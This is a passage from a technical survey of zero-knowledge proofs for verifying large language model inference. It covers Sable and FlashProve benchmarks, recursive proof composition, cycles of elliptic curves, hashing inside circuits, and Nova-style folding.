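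Lookups also require the prover to commit to intermediate values. These include the activations passed between layers, because the model rounds and limits them. At those points, Sable's linking resembles the shared commitments of NanoZK and zkComposer, but all of Sable's layers share one transcript, and the prover settles the claims of both neighbouring layers within the same proof.

### Sable on complete models

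Sable's prover first runs the model forward, committing to each layer's values and counting the lookups. To save memory, it keeps only the activations between layers. It derives the random numbers for the lookups only after all the commitments are in the transcript, because a prover that knew these numbers beforehand could choose false values that satisfy the lookup equation. The prover then goes through the layers in reverse, recomputing their values and passing the claims back. At the end it opens the commitments together.

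The client has the text at both ends of this chain, the reply and the prompt. At the reply end, if the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the prover uses lookups to show that each reply token scores at least as high as every other token in the vocabulary. At the prompt end, the claims are about the first activations, which are rows of the embedding table. The client knows which rows the prompt's tokens select, so a sumcheck reduces these claims to a single claim about the committed table.

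Solberg measured the following results on one RTX PRO 6000 graphics card. The checking times are for a single CPU core.

| Model | Text in one proof | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 × 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 tokens | 253.1 s | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 × 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |
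| Qwen3-32B | 1 × 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | 165.1 MiB | 26.5 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 × 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s |

In each sequence, only the last 16 tokens are generated text, and the rest is the prompt. This split hardly affects the proving time, because the prover covers every position. Four sequences in one proof take 2.74 times as long as one, because they share the work on the weights and the lookup table. One long sequence takes more work to prove than four short ones of the same total length, because attention compares each token with all earlier ones. A provider can't batch sequences from different clients, though, because checking a batched proof requires all of its prompts and replies, so each client would see the others' text.

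Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model in which each token uses 8 of 128 sub-networks, called experts, in every layer. Its proof binds all 30.5 billion weights but covers only the selected experts' computations. The prover commits to the index numbers of these experts. A sumcheck reduces a claim about an expert's output to a claim about that expert's weights, and a second sumcheck, over the index numbers, reduces this to a claim about the committed stack of all experts' weights. With zero knowledge added, this method could keep the choice of experts secret.

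The checking times are high partly because the verifier is not fully compiled. Checking the proof for Qwen2.5-32B takes 18.8 seconds, of which the compiled code accounts for 1.3. Most of the rest is spent on Python code that handles 1.4 million messages and on hashing through a Python interface. Solberg estimates that a fully compiled verifier would take a few seconds.

### FlashProve and other large-model provers

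FlashProve, which Anthropic published on 2 November 2026, shows that a prover can hide the weights of a much larger model with similar resources. Help Net Security lists EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare as collaborators. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter mixture of experts with about 17 billion parameters active for each token. One H100 graphics card proves 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each in 223 seconds, or about 110 tokens per second. Each proof is about 18.8 MB, and checking it takes 21 seconds on one CPU thread or 17 seconds on 24. This small difference implies that about 80 per cent of the verifier's work must run in sequence.

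Solberg describes FlashProve as an interactive oracle proof, in which the prover commits to long messages and the verifier reads a few random positions of each. Like Sable, it relies on hashes and error-correcting codes. Solberg's description includes no recursive step, and FlashProve's 18.8 MB proof would be large for one that had been recursively compressed. FlashProve streams its weights in layer-sized segments, but Sable does too, so this doesn't imply a separate proof for each layer.

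FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter per token, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. The comparison is rough because the graphics cards differ. FlashProve's figure also includes the time spent on zero knowledge, but its requests are shorter, so attention accounts for less of the work.

The two proofs also differ in how much of a reply they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one generated token, the highest-scoring one after the 1,024-token window. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser rule that also accepts some lower-scoring tokens. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the developers found no measurable difference in speed between the two modes. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply and the stopping rule. FlashProve has no such rule, so a provider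 can cut a reply short and still prove it.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists further limits from Anthropic's technical report. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, handles at most 1,024 tokens, and doesn't hide the architecture. Proving time might also reveal something about the weights.

Like zkComposer's masks, FlashProve's hiding commitment to the weights allows only a limited number of openings. Solberg gives a maximum of 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. After that, the provider has to commit to the model again, which takes 39 minutes. At the measured speed, a single H100 would need almost five years to reach the limit.

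zkLLM had already proved a complete Llama-2-7B inference in 2024, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives its proving time as 388.3 seconds, with a 183 kB proof that takes 2.36 seconds to check. VerInf, another earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae.

DeepProve combines sumchecks with LogUp and GKR. Gailly and colleagues use it to prove GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 inference from the embedding to the choice of the next token. These models are smaller than the ones proved with Sable and FlashProve. Lim and Yong modified a copy of DeepProve to build a prover that splits the proof by layer. Their prover uses sumchecks to pass claims along within each part and shared commitments to link one part to the next.

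The start-up Attestable reports results for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company labels these as alpha results, limits the text to a 16K-token window and converts the matrix products to integers. Infobae reports a speed of 53 to 77 tokens per second and says Attestable hasn't published its code. The company hasn't disclosed its proof system either, so outsiders can't tell how it links the layers or check the method's security.

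### Spreading one transcript over several machines

The single transcript that links the layers also makes them hard to prove in parallel. Sable's transcript for 4,096 tokens contains about 506,000 challenges, and each one depends on everything before it. To make parallel proving easier, zkComposer gives each part its own transcript.

Encoding and hashing a layer's values doesn't depend on challenges, so once the activations exist, different machines could do this for different layers at the same time. In Sable, the forward pass that does the encoding and hashing takes 0.26 seconds per layer for 4,096 tokens. The backward pass takes 1.01 seconds, and the final opening steps take another 0.30.

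Machines with a fast connection can also share a single sumcheck. Suppose the sum has 8,192 terms and each of four machines holds 2,048 of them. In each round, every machine computes the polynomial for its own terms. A coordinator adds the four polynomials, hashes the result into the transcript and sends the new challenge to all the machines. Each round halves the number of terms, so after 11 rounds every machine has one term left, and the coordinator finishes the last two rounds alone. The result is the same proof that a single machine would have produced, so there are no separate proofs to merge.

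The connection between machines has to be fast because many rounds are very short. In Solberg's measurements of one layer at 4,096 tokens, 4,600 short rounds took 80 milliseconds, while 630 long rounds took about 400. If each round needs one exchange between machines and each exchange takes 0.1 milliseconds, splitting the short rounds across machines would add 460 milliseconds of waiting, nearly six times as long as those rounds take on one card. Splitting only the long rounds would add 63 milliseconds and divide the 400 milliseconds of work among the machines. A cluster in one building could therefore speed up a Sable proof, but volunteers' computers on the internet could not.

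Solberg reduced communication delays even on a single graphics card by moving the transcript from the CPU to the card, so the card no longer had to wait for the CPU after each round. Spreading each hash over several threads cut the transcript step of a round from 25.9 to 8.8 microseconds.

A provider with many customers may not need to divide individual proofs, because it can give each machine a different request. The total number of tokens proved per minute then grows with the number of machines. DeepProve's rate for several machines is also a total per minute, so a client can't work out from it how long one reply takes to prove. Dividing a proof matters when the client is waiting for it, or when one machine doesn't have enough memory, as when Sable's card runs out at 32,768 tokens.

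### What remains without recursion

Sable's results show that layers can be linked without recursion, even in a large model. But clients still lack a proof that is small and quick to check, and providers lack an easy way to divide the proving among machines that work independently.

Most of the proof's size comes from the commitments rather than the sumcheck polynomials. Sable stores its committed values in about 32,600 long columns. The verifier picks 153 random places, and at each one the prover reveals four numbers from every column. At four bytes per number, these values take up 76 of the proof's 134.8 MiB. Every additional layer adds columns and sumcheck messages, so the proof grows with the depth of the model. For Qwen2.5-32B, it averages about 2.1 MiB per layer.

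Solberg has already reduced the proof from 360 MiB, largely by packing the values into fewer, longer columns. At 100 megabits per second, a client would still need about 11 seconds to download the reduced proof, compared with 1.5 seconds for a FlashProve proof.

zkLLM's proof of 183 kB shows that a sumcheck-based proof of a large model can be far smaller. It uses a commitment based on elliptic curves, which has short openings but requires arithmetic in a much larger field. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, although part of that gain comes from a newer graphics card. A prover that wants both the speed of hash-based commitments and a short final proof needs a further step. Solberg plans to add one in which a second proof shows that the verifier accepted the first.

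## Checking proofs inside another proof

A verifier is a program that reads a proof and some public values, then accepts or rejects the proof. A designer can write this program as a circuit, just as they would a layer of a model. A prover can then prove that the verifier accepts a certain proof without revealing that proof. This new proof is called a recursive proof. If its circuit contains two verifiers, one new proof replaces two old ones, and the prover can repeat this step until only one proof is left.

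### Two proofs in, one proof out

Take the toy model again, with h = 2x and y = h + 3. The provider has a sub-proof π₁ for the first layer and a sub-proof π₂ for the second. The outer circuit has the public inputs C_W, x and y. Its witness consists of π₁, π₂ and two commitments, B₁ and B₂. The circuit makes three checks:

1. The first layer's verifier accepts π₁ for C_W, x and B₁.
2. The second layer's verifier accepts π₂ for C_W, B₂ and y.
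3. B₁ equals B₂.

The provider proves this circuit and sends the proof with the reply. The client runs one verifier on C_W, x and y, and never sees the sub-proofs or the commitments.

The third check rules out the false reply of 7. Using a single variable B in the first two checks is safer still, because it removes the need for a comparison that the designer might forget.

The sub-proofs don't need to be zero-knowledge if they never leave the provider's machines. In Sable, for example, Solberg plans to add zero knowledge only in the outer layers.

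The outer proof must show that the provider holds π₁ and π₂, not just that such proofs exist, because short proofs of false statements exist too. The security argument therefore uses knowledge extractors to recover the two sub-proofs from the outer proof, and then the weights and activations from each sub-proof. Each further level of recursion adds a round of extraction, which weakens the security guarantee.

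### From Valiant's merged proofs to the first implementation

Recursive proofs go back to Valiant's 2008 paper *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency*, which describes a hypothetical computation so long that generations of people have to take turns running it. Each generation hands over the current memory state and wants to add a short proof that it is correct. A record of all earlier states would be far too long, and the short proofs known at the time didn't help because the prover had to keep the entire computation in memory.

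Valiant solved this by merging proofs in pairs. A program T₀ checks one step of the computation. A program T₁ checks the claim that two steps lead from state s₁ to state s₃. It takes as private input a middle state s₂ and two proofs, one for the step from s₁ to s₂ and one for the step from s₂ to s₃. T₂ does the same with two proofs about T₁ and so covers four steps, T₃ covers eight, and so on. The middle state and the two proofs each have length k, and so does the merged proof, so proofs don't grow as they are merged. The two halves are linked because s₂ appears in both claims. In a proof of inference, the boundary commitment plays the role of s₂.

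A single machine can build these proofs with little memory. After 13 steps, for example, it holds one proof for steps 1 to 8, one for steps 9 to 12 and one for step 13. Whoever continues the computation checks these three proofs and confirms that each starts from the state where the previous one ended. Valiant named this incrementally verifiable computation.

The construction was theoretical. The only short non-interactive proofs then known took their challenges from a random oracle, an idealized hash function that everyone can query but no program computes. A circuit can't contain such a function, so Valiant had to assume that suitable proofs exist without one.

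Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer later extended the idea from a single chain of steps to a network, and called the result proof-carrying data. Each message carries a proof that the message and its entire history follow a given rule. A participant can receive several messages and combine them, so the history can branch and rejoin, as computation does in a transformer with residual connections.

*Scalable Zero Knowledge via Cycles of Elliptic Curves* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2014) presented the first working implementation. It proved that programs ran correctly on a simple 32-bit processor, one instruction at a time. Each proof covered the latest instruction and the verification of the preceding proof. Proving each instruction took 35.5 seconds on one thread, compared with about 0.05 seconds in an earlier system without recursion. But the earlier system needed about 3.1 MB of memory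 per instruction, while the recursive prover needed about 1 GB in total and produced a 374-byte proof, regardless of the program's length.

### A tree for 64 layers

Suppose a provider proves Qwen2.5-32B in parts, with one sub-proof for the attention half of each layer and one for the MLP half. The 64 layers give 128 sub-proofs. Merging neighbours in pairs leaves 64 proofs, then 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so there are seven levels of merging. Each merge reduces the number of proofs by one, so there are 127 merges in total. The embedding and the output head need two more sub-proofs, which a final circuit can check together with the last merged proof.

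Every merged proof has to expose enough for the next merge to check. It carries C_W, the numbers of the first and last part it covers, and the commitments at its two ends. To merge a proof for parts 1 to 4 with a proof for parts 5 to 8, the circuit verifies both and then checks that

- both carry the same C_W,
- part 5 comes directly after part 4,
- the commitment at the end of part 4 equals the one at the start of part 5.

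The new proof covers parts 1 to 8, and the commitment in the middle becomes part of its witness. The final circuit requires the range to be 1 to 128, so the provider can't leave out a layer. It also connects the two remaining commitments to the embedding and the output head, so only C_W, x and y stay public.

The time depends mostly on how many machines the provider has. The following table uses made-up times of 30 seconds for each sub-proof and 5 seconds for each merge, and it ignores the time for sending data between machines.

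| Machines | Sub-proofs | Merges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,840 s | 635 s | 4,475 s |
| 8 | 480 s | 90 s | 570 s |
| 128 | 30 s | 35 s | 65 s |

With 128 machines, the merges take longer than the sub-proofs, since each of the seven levels has to wait for the one below. Most machines are idle during the upper levels, which have only a few merges each.

The provider could also merge in a chain, adding one sub-proof at a time to the proof of everything before it. This again takes 127 merges, but each one needs the result of the last, so the chain takes 635 seconds however many machines there are. A chain suits computations whose steps arrive one after another, like those of Ben-Sasson and colleagues. For a model whose activations all exist before proving starts, a tree is faster if several machines share the work. On a single machine both take equally long, but the chain needs less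 memory because it holds only two proofs at a time, while a tree built in Valiant's order holds up to eight.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* applies trees of this kind to a version of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The prover cuts the activation matrix X and the weight matrix W into short segments, each much smaller than a layer, and makes a proof for each segment. It then pairs each proof for X with the matching proof for W and merges the pairs in a binary tree. Further merges combine the proofs for the matrices in each layer, and then the proofs for the layers of the model.

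This system links activations with a fingerprint instead of a commitment. The prover multiplies the entries of a tensor by powers of a random number z and adds the results, so the entries 10 and 6 give 10 + 6z. The circuit compares the fingerprint of one component's output with that of the next component's input. It checks the weights separately against a published hash.

A fingerprint is safe only if the prover fixes both tensors before it learns z. If it knows that z = 2, it can replace 10 and 6 with 4 and 9, because both pairs give 22. This is a problem when the system saves work by proving a weight matrix once and reusing that proof for later requests. The stored proof contains sums that depend on z, so later requests must use a z that the prover already knows. Reuse therefore needs further protection against tensors chosen to produce a matching fingerprint.

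### Each layer has to shrink

Merging proofs saves the client work only if the circuit that checks a proof is smaller than the circuit the proof is about. *Proof-Carrying Data from Accumulation Schemes* (Bünz, Chiesa and colleagues, 2020) states the usual requirement that the verifier's running time grow more slowly than the statement.

For example, a proof system's verifier might need 20,000·log₂(N) equations to check a proof about N equations. If the first proof covers about a billion equations (2^30), the circuit that verifies it has 600,000. A second proof covers that circuit, and the circuit that verifies the second proof has 384,000 equations. The next two circuits have 371,000 and 370,000, and further recursion barely reduces the size. A circuit that merges two proofs contains two verifiers, so its size levels off at somewhat more than twice as many equations.

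There may be no such floor when the verifier's work is proportional to the size of the statement. If checking N equations takes 1.5·N equations, each layer of recursion is larger than the last. NanoZK comes close to this case because its checking time grows roughly in proportion to the circuit. A circuit that contained NanoZK's complete verifier would save little or nothing, even though the proofs are small.

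Sable is the opposite case, with a very large proof and a verifier whose work grows slowly. Between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, the number of values the prover has to commit to while running the model grows 5.4-fold, while the verifier's hashing grows only 2.2-fold and its multiplications 1.5-fold. But the outer circuit has to read a 134.8 MiB proof, so the first recursive layer is large, though still much smaller than the main proof.

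The layers can use different settings. Sable's prover adds redundancy to its committed data with an error-correcting code, so that a false value shows up in many places. At rate 1/2, the encoded data is twice as long as the original, and the verifier makes 153 random queries. At rate 1/16, it would be 16 times as long, but by Solberg's formula about 38 queries would give the same security. Fewer queries make the proof shorter. The extra encoding would be far too much work for the main proof, which covers about 117 billion values, but manageable for a small last layer. Solberg plans a low rate for that layer but hasn't said which.

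### Arithmetic in the wrong field

For proofs based on elliptic curves, the verifier and the circuit calculate in different fields. The two coordinates of a point on the curve are numbers modulo a prime q. If the curve has r points, multiplying any point by r gives the curve's zero point, so multipliers count modulo r. The proof system proves statements about numbers modulo r, but its verifier mostly adds points, which requires arithmetic modulo q.

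Ben-Sasson and colleagues explain why their proof system can't use a curve with q = r, though such a curve would be convenient. The system relies on pairings, an operation on two curve points that makes very short proofs possible. Pairings require r to divide q^k − 1 for some small k. If q equaled r, r would have to divide r^k − 1, but that division always leaves a remainder of r − 1.

A circuit can imitate arithmetic in the other field, but it needs many more equations than for arithmetic in its own. The difficult part is reducing a product modulo the other field's prime. Bowe, Grigg and Hopwood (2019), in *Halo*, describe the best method they know, which writes the product in binary and adds up the remainders of the powers of two. To reduce 50 modulo 7, the circuit splits it into 32 + 16 + 2. These leave remainders of 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 8. Both 50 and 8 are 1 more than a multiple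 of 7. The product of two 255-bit numbers has up to 510 bits, and each bit needs its own equation, whereas a whole multiplication in the circuit's own field takes one.

Ben-Sasson and colleagues avoided the problem with a cycle of two curves whose numbers are swapped. A cycle small enough to check by hand consists of these two:

- y² = x³ + 3, with coordinates modulo 7, has 13 points.
- y² = x³ + 6, with coordinates modulo 13, has 7 points.

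Both counts include the extra "point at infinity" that every such curve has. Proofs on the first curve are about numbers modulo 13, and their verifier calculates modulo 7. For the second curve, the two moduli are swapped. Each curve is therefore suited to checking proofs from the other, so the prover alternates between them.

Cycles of curves that support pairings are rare. Ben-Sasson and colleagues used about 610,000 core-hours to search for theirs. Their cycle has 298-bit primes, which gave 80 bits of security. Bowe and colleagues estimated that adequate security needs primes of roughly 780 bits, and arithmetic with numbers that long is slow. Pairing-based proofs of this kind also need the same kind of secret setup as KZG commitments.

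Halo avoids both drawbacks by not using pairings. Bowe and colleagues use a cycle of ordinary curves over 255-bit primes, and such curves are easy to find. Without pairings, one step of verification takes time proportional to the size of the statement, so they carry this step forward from proof to proof and do it once at the end. This idea later developed into folding.

The DeepSeek system uses Pickles, a recursion framework built on another two-curve cycle. It uses one curve for the complicated circuits and the other only to verify the result and wrap it in a compact proof, which can be checked again on the first curve. The circuits for the model's layers can then all use the same field, but each recursion step needs an extra wrapping proof.

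Hash-based proofs such as Sable's don't need elliptic curves, so they largely avoid the mismatch. Sable's verifier works in the same 31-bit field as the model's circuit, and in extensions of that field whose elements each consist of four or eight base-field elements. Multiplying two elements of the smaller extension by the schoolbook method takes 16 base-field multiplications, far fewer operations than emulating a 255-bit field. Most of the verifier's work is hashing.

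### Hash functions inside a circuit

Every verifier that uses the Fiat–Shamir transform recomputes challenges with a hash function. A hash-based verifier also checks thousands of Merkle paths. Ordinary hash functions such as SHA-256 and BLAKE3 are designed for processors, which can shift or combine whole words in a single instruction. A circuit has only addition and multiplication, so the XOR of two bits a and b, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, becomes a + b − 2ab. This formula works on single bits, so a simple circuit splits every word into bits and uses an equation for each bit.

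Solberg's circuit for BLAKE3 works with bytes and lookup tables instead. A 32-bit word doesn't fit in Sable's field, so the circuit stores it as four bytes. To add the bytes 200, 100 and 50, it records the result as 94 with a carry of 1, and one equation checks that 200 + 100 + 50 = 94 + 256·1. For XOR, it looks up the two input bytes in a table with all 65,536 combinations. Rotating a word by 8 or 16 bits only reorders its bytes. For rotations by 7 or 12 bits, the table gives the XOR result in two pieces, which the circuit rejoins in a different order.

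The basic unit of BLAKE3 is the compression, which processes a 64-byte block with 56 calls to a small mixing function. Proving each call takes one row of 80 values, or cells. Padding brings the 56 rows to 64, and inputs and outputs take some more rows, for a total of 5,344 cells per compression.

The linking problem recurs on a small scale in these rows, because each row takes words that other rows produced, and a prover could try to use different words. Solberg gives every word an address and uses LogUp to check that each read returns what the circuit wrote there. In one test, a forged proof used one message word in the input rows and another in the mixing rows, and the verifier rejected it.

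Another option is a hash function made from field operations. Ben-Sasson and colleagues used one that adds up fixed random numbers, where the input bits select which numbers to include. For example, with the numbers 17, 58 and 93, the input 1, 0, 1 selects 17 and 93, which add up to 110, or 9 modulo 101. The function they used takes at most 300 gates in a circuit, compared with tens of thousands for SHA-256.

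Newer algebraic hashes such as Poseidon and Rescue raise field elements to a fixed power and mix the results. Bowe and colleagues use Rescue with fifth powers, each of which a circuit can compute with three multiplications. Kimchi, the proof system that Pickles works with, has a special gate for Poseidon.

Solberg expects that an algebraic hash would reduce the computation in Sable's recursion several-fold but keeps BLAKE3 to avoid relying on a further security assumption. The switch would also slow the main prover, because the outer circuit has to compute the same hash as the main proof. The main prover would have to hash hundreds of gigabytes with a function much slower than BLAKE3 on ordinary hardware.

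### Keys for different kinds of layer

A verifier uses a verification key, a short value that anyone can compute from a circuit, to identify which circuit a proof is about. An attention proof and an MLP proof have different keys, and a merged proof has a third.

The simplest solution is to build the keys into the merging circuits. Valiant's programs work this way, since T₃ checks proofs about T₂, and T₂ checks proofs about T₁. The tree of 128 sub-proofs needs seven merging circuits, one for each level. The lowest contains the keys for attention and MLP, and each of the others contains the key of the level below. This approach works well as long as all layers have the same shape. With three kinds of sub-proof that can appear in any order, the lowest level alone would need up to nine circuits.

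A more flexible circuit takes the keys as part of its witness, but then it has to check them. Otherwise the provider could supply the key for a circuit with no equations, which accepts any pair of boundary commitments, and the proof would verify even if nobody had run the layer. The merging circuit can check each key against a public list, such as a Merkle tree that gives the permitted key for every position in the model.

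A circuit that merges its own earlier proofs can't have its verification key built in, because the key depends on the finished circuit. Instead, the circuit can take the key as a public input, use it to check the earlier proofs, and require that those proofs had the same key among their public inputs. When the client checks the last proof, it also checks that this key is the correct one.

Since the keys are in the witness, the client doesn't have to learn which circuits the provider used. Cong and colleagues use recursion to hide the model's architecture. Their prover reduces the claim about the whole network to claims about single matrix operations, then uses a recursive zkSNARK to prove that it did so correctly. For M operations on n × n matrices, the final proof's size and checking time grow with the logarithm of M·n.

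### Shrinking Sable's verifier

In Sable, much of the work on recursion went into changing the inner proof. The original verifier needed 17.8 million BLAKE3 compressions to check a proof for all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B and 4,096 tokens. Solberg estimated that a recursive layer for this verifier would take more than a third as much work as the main proof, so Solberg redesigned parts of the main protocol. The table gives the number of compressions, in millions, after each group of changes.

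| Change | Proof size | Transcript | Merkle trees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original protocol | 360.0 MiB | 10.56 | 7.20 | 17.77 |
| Fixed tables committed, last openings not hashed, small tensors packed | 224 MiB | about 2.1 | 4.1 | about 6.2 |
| Attention probabilities and weights packed | 154.9 MiB | 2.15 | 3.09 | 5.24 |
| One Merkle tree for columns of different lengths | 132.5 MiB | 2.12 | 2.48 | 4.60 |
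| Simpler transcript hash, claims combined layer by layer | 134.1 MiB | 1.72 | 2.50 | 4.22 |

One of the largest savings came from leaving the queried values out of the transcript. The prover reveals these values after the verifier picks the random places to query. The original protocol hashed them into the transcript, but no challenge comes after them, so the hashing didn't protect anything. The verifier still checks the values against their Merkle trees. For a single layer, this change cut the data to be hashed from 11.0 to 1.5 MiB.

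Every query opens every column, so the amount of hashing depends more on the number of columns than on the amount of data they hold. The packing reduced hashing by cutting the number of columns from about 84,800 to 32,600, while the padding added 2.5 per cent to the committed data.

Columns of different lengths originally needed separate Merkle trees, and each query needed a path in every tree. Now the shorter columns are added to the longest columns' tree at a higher level, where the number of nodes matches their length, so each query needs only one path.

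The transcript originally used BLAKE3's standard tree mode, in which every challenge takes one compression for each level of a tree. Solberg replaced it with a chain that takes one compression per challenge. A proof has roughly half a million challenges, so this removes many compressions. The counts for the older versions are lower bounds because they assume only two compressions per challenge, so the real reduction is somewhat larger than the table shows.

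Two further changes reduced the verifier's arithmetic. Some public columns have a regular pattern, such as the row numbers from 0 to 7. The polynomial for this column is x₀ + 2x₁ + 4x₂, where the variables are the binary digits of the row number. The verifier can evaluate this formula directly instead of going through all the entries. The large lookup table has no such formula, so Solberg commits to it once in advance and lets the prover open it like any other committed data. On a small test model, committing to the fixed tables reduced the number of entries the verifier had to process from 4.7 billion to about 30,000.

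### What the first recursive layer would cost

Solberg has built and measured the BLAKE3 circuit but not the rest of the recursive layer. The available figures therefore have different standing:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compressions in the verifier | 4.22 million | exact count |
| Cells per compression | 5,344 | finished circuit |
| Proving time per compression | 1.3 µs | measured, in blocks of 262,144 |
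| Hashing for one main proof | about 5.5 s | count multiplied by measured time |
| Multiplications in the smaller extension field | 11.0 million | exact count, but no circuit yet |
| Entire first recursive layer | about 10% of the main proof | cost model |

The 5.5 seconds are 6 per cent of the main proof's 92.5 seconds. For 16,384 tokens, the same calculation gives 12 seconds, or 3 per cent. The rate of 1.3 microseconds holds only for large blocks. In blocks of 65,536, a compression takes 2.4 microseconds, because many short steps take about as long for a small block as for a large one. The paper's abstract gives 2.8 microseconds, at which the hashing would take about 12 seconds instead of 5.5. All these measurements leave out the last opening step, which the blocks of a recursive layer would share.

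The estimate of 10 per cent is less certain. It assumes 4,096 cells per compression and about 1.8×10^10 cells in total. The finished circuit uses 5,344 cells per compression, which brings hashing alone to about 2.3×10^10 cells. If the cost grew in proportion, the layer would take about 13 per cent of the main proof's time. The cost model has also underestimated before, when it predicted 37.7 seconds for the main proof.

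The missing arithmetic should matter less than the hashing. The estimate uses 16 cells for each extension-field operation, for a total of between 1 and 2 per cent of all cells. Even if a real circuit needed five times as many cells for this arithmetic, hashing would still dominate.

Several parts remain to be built:

- circuits for arithmetic in both extension fields;
- a recorder that runs the verifier on a main proof and writes down every intermediate value as the witness for the recursive layer;
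- a way to cut this witness into segments, so that circuits of a fixed size can handle verifiers of different lengths;
- outer layers with zero knowledge, which need hiding commitments and masked sumcheck messages;
- the last layer, with its low-rate code and short proof.

The segments could also make this stage easier to run in parallel than the main proof. By the time recursion starts, the main transcript is complete and all its challenges are known, so different machines could each check a different stretch of it. The circuits that merge their proofs would have to check that each stretch starts from the hash state where the previous one ended.

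The client would still do a small part of the hashing. C_W is a SHA-256 hash of the top nodes of the weight trees, and Solberg's design keeps SHA-256 out of the circuit, so the recursive proof would expose the top nodes, and the client would hash them and compare the result with C_W. These nodes are the same for every request to a model, so a client would need to do this only once.

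## Folding many claims into one before proving

Every merge in a recursive tree requires a proof about a circuit that contains whole verifiers. Folding reduces the computation each merge needs by postponing verification. The prover combines two unproved claims into one claim of the same size, adds each further claim in the same way, and proves only the final combined claim. Cryptographers also call this accumulation, and they call the running combined claim the accumulator.

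The basic tool is a random linear combination. Suppose a verifier has to check that a₁ = b₁ and a₂ = b₂. It can pick a random number r and check a₁ + r·a₂ = b₁ + r·b₂ instead. The combined equation always holds if both equations are true, and holds for at most one value of r if either is false. For the false equations 7 = 6 and 8 = 9, that value is r = 1. In a field with about 2^254 elements, a random r almost never equals that value. A thousand equations combine in the same way, so the verifier does a thousand quick additions and one slow check.

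Halo already postponed one slow step of verification, but its prover still had to make a proof at every stage. Nova, the scheme that made folding popular, postpones everything and makes no proof until the end.

### Nova's relaxed equation

This kind of combination doesn't preserve multiplication. For example, the pairs (2, 4) and (3, 9) both satisfy x·x = y, but combining them with r = 5 gives x = 2 + 5·3 = 17 and y = 4 + 5·9 = 49, while 17² is 289. *Nova* (Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, 2022) solves this problem by loosening the equation.

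Their circuits use a format called R1CS, in which every constraint multiplies one sum of the circuit's values by another and sets the result equal to a third. Let z be the list of all values, including the witness, the public inputs and the constant 1. The whole circuit is then

Az∘Bz = Cz,

where the matrices A, B and C hold the coefficients of the sums, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. For z = z₁ + r·z₂, the left side becomes

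Az₁∘Bz₁ + r·(Az₁∘Bz₂ + Az₂∘Bz₁) + r²·(Az₂∘Bz₂),

while the right side is only Cz₁ + r·Cz₂. The middle term on the left has no counterpart, and the last term has a factor of r² instead of r. The constant 1 has also turned into 1 + r. Nova therefore adds a number u and an error vector E:

Az∘Bz = u·Cz + E.

An ordinary claim has u = 1 and E = 0. To fold two relaxed claims, the prover sets u = u₁ + r·u₂, which makes u·Cz equal to

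u₁·Cz₁ + r·(u₁·Cz₂ + u₂·Cz₁) + r²·u₂·Cz₂.

Subtracting this from the expanded left side, and using Az₁∘Bz₁ − u₁·Cz₁ = E₁ and the same rule for the second claim, leaves the new error:

E = E₁ + r·T + r²·E₂, with T = Az₁∘Bz₂ + Az₂∘Bz₁ − u₁·Cz₂ − u₂·Cz₁.

T is the cross term. The example has a single constraint, in which Az and Bz are both x, and Cz is y:

- x = 2 + 5·3 = 17
- y = 4 + 5·9 = 49
- u = 1 + 5·1 = 6
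- T = 2·3 + 3·2 − 1·9 − 1·4 = −1
- E = 0 + 5·(−1) + 25·0 = −5

The folded claim is true, since 17² = 289 and 6·49 − 5 = 289.

Suppose a cheating prover replaces (3, 9) with (3, 10). The formula gives T = −2, and the folded claim has y = 54 and E = −10. This claim is false because 6·54 − 10 is 314, not 289. The prover could lie about the cross term and use T = −7, which gives E = −35 and 6·54 − 35 = 289. But it must commit to T before learning r, and T = −7 works only if r is 0 or 5.

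Each claim contains Pedersen commitments to the witness and to E, and the prover sends a commitment to T, so the verifier never sees the lists. Adding two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, so the verifier can compute the commitment to 2 + 5 × 3 = 17 from the commitments to 2 and 3. The verifier therefore needs only a few curve operations to merge two claims, however large the circuit is.

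In the security proof, the knowledge extractor runs the prover several times with different challenges. If the prover answers r = 5 with x = 17 and r = 7 with x = 23, the extractor recovers the two original witnesses by computing (23 − 17)/(7 − 5) = 3 and then 17 − 5·3 = 2. It needs a third run to recover the error vectors.

### The checks that remain

The final accumulator by itself proves nothing about the original claims. Any x, y and u satisfy the relaxed equation with a suitable E, such as −11 in 17² = 6·50 − 11. A provider could therefore leave out a false claim or invent an accumulator. The verifier has to know that every claim was included, that each merge used the correct challenge and combined the commitments correctly, and that the final accumulator satisfies its equation.

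A client can check the merges itself, but then it needs the commitments from every step, so its downloads and work grow with the number of claims. Folding produces a single short proof only if the prover also proves that the merges were done correctly.

In Nova, the circuit for each step merges the accumulator for the earlier steps with the claim about the latest step, then carries out the next step of the computation. It outputs a hash of the step number, the starting value, the current value and the new accumulator. The following step has to supply data that matches this hash. At the end, the prover holds one accumulator and one claim that it hasn't folded yet, which together cover the whole computation.

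The current value in the hash links the steps. In the toy model, the first step's hash would contain h = 10, so the second step couldn't start from 4.

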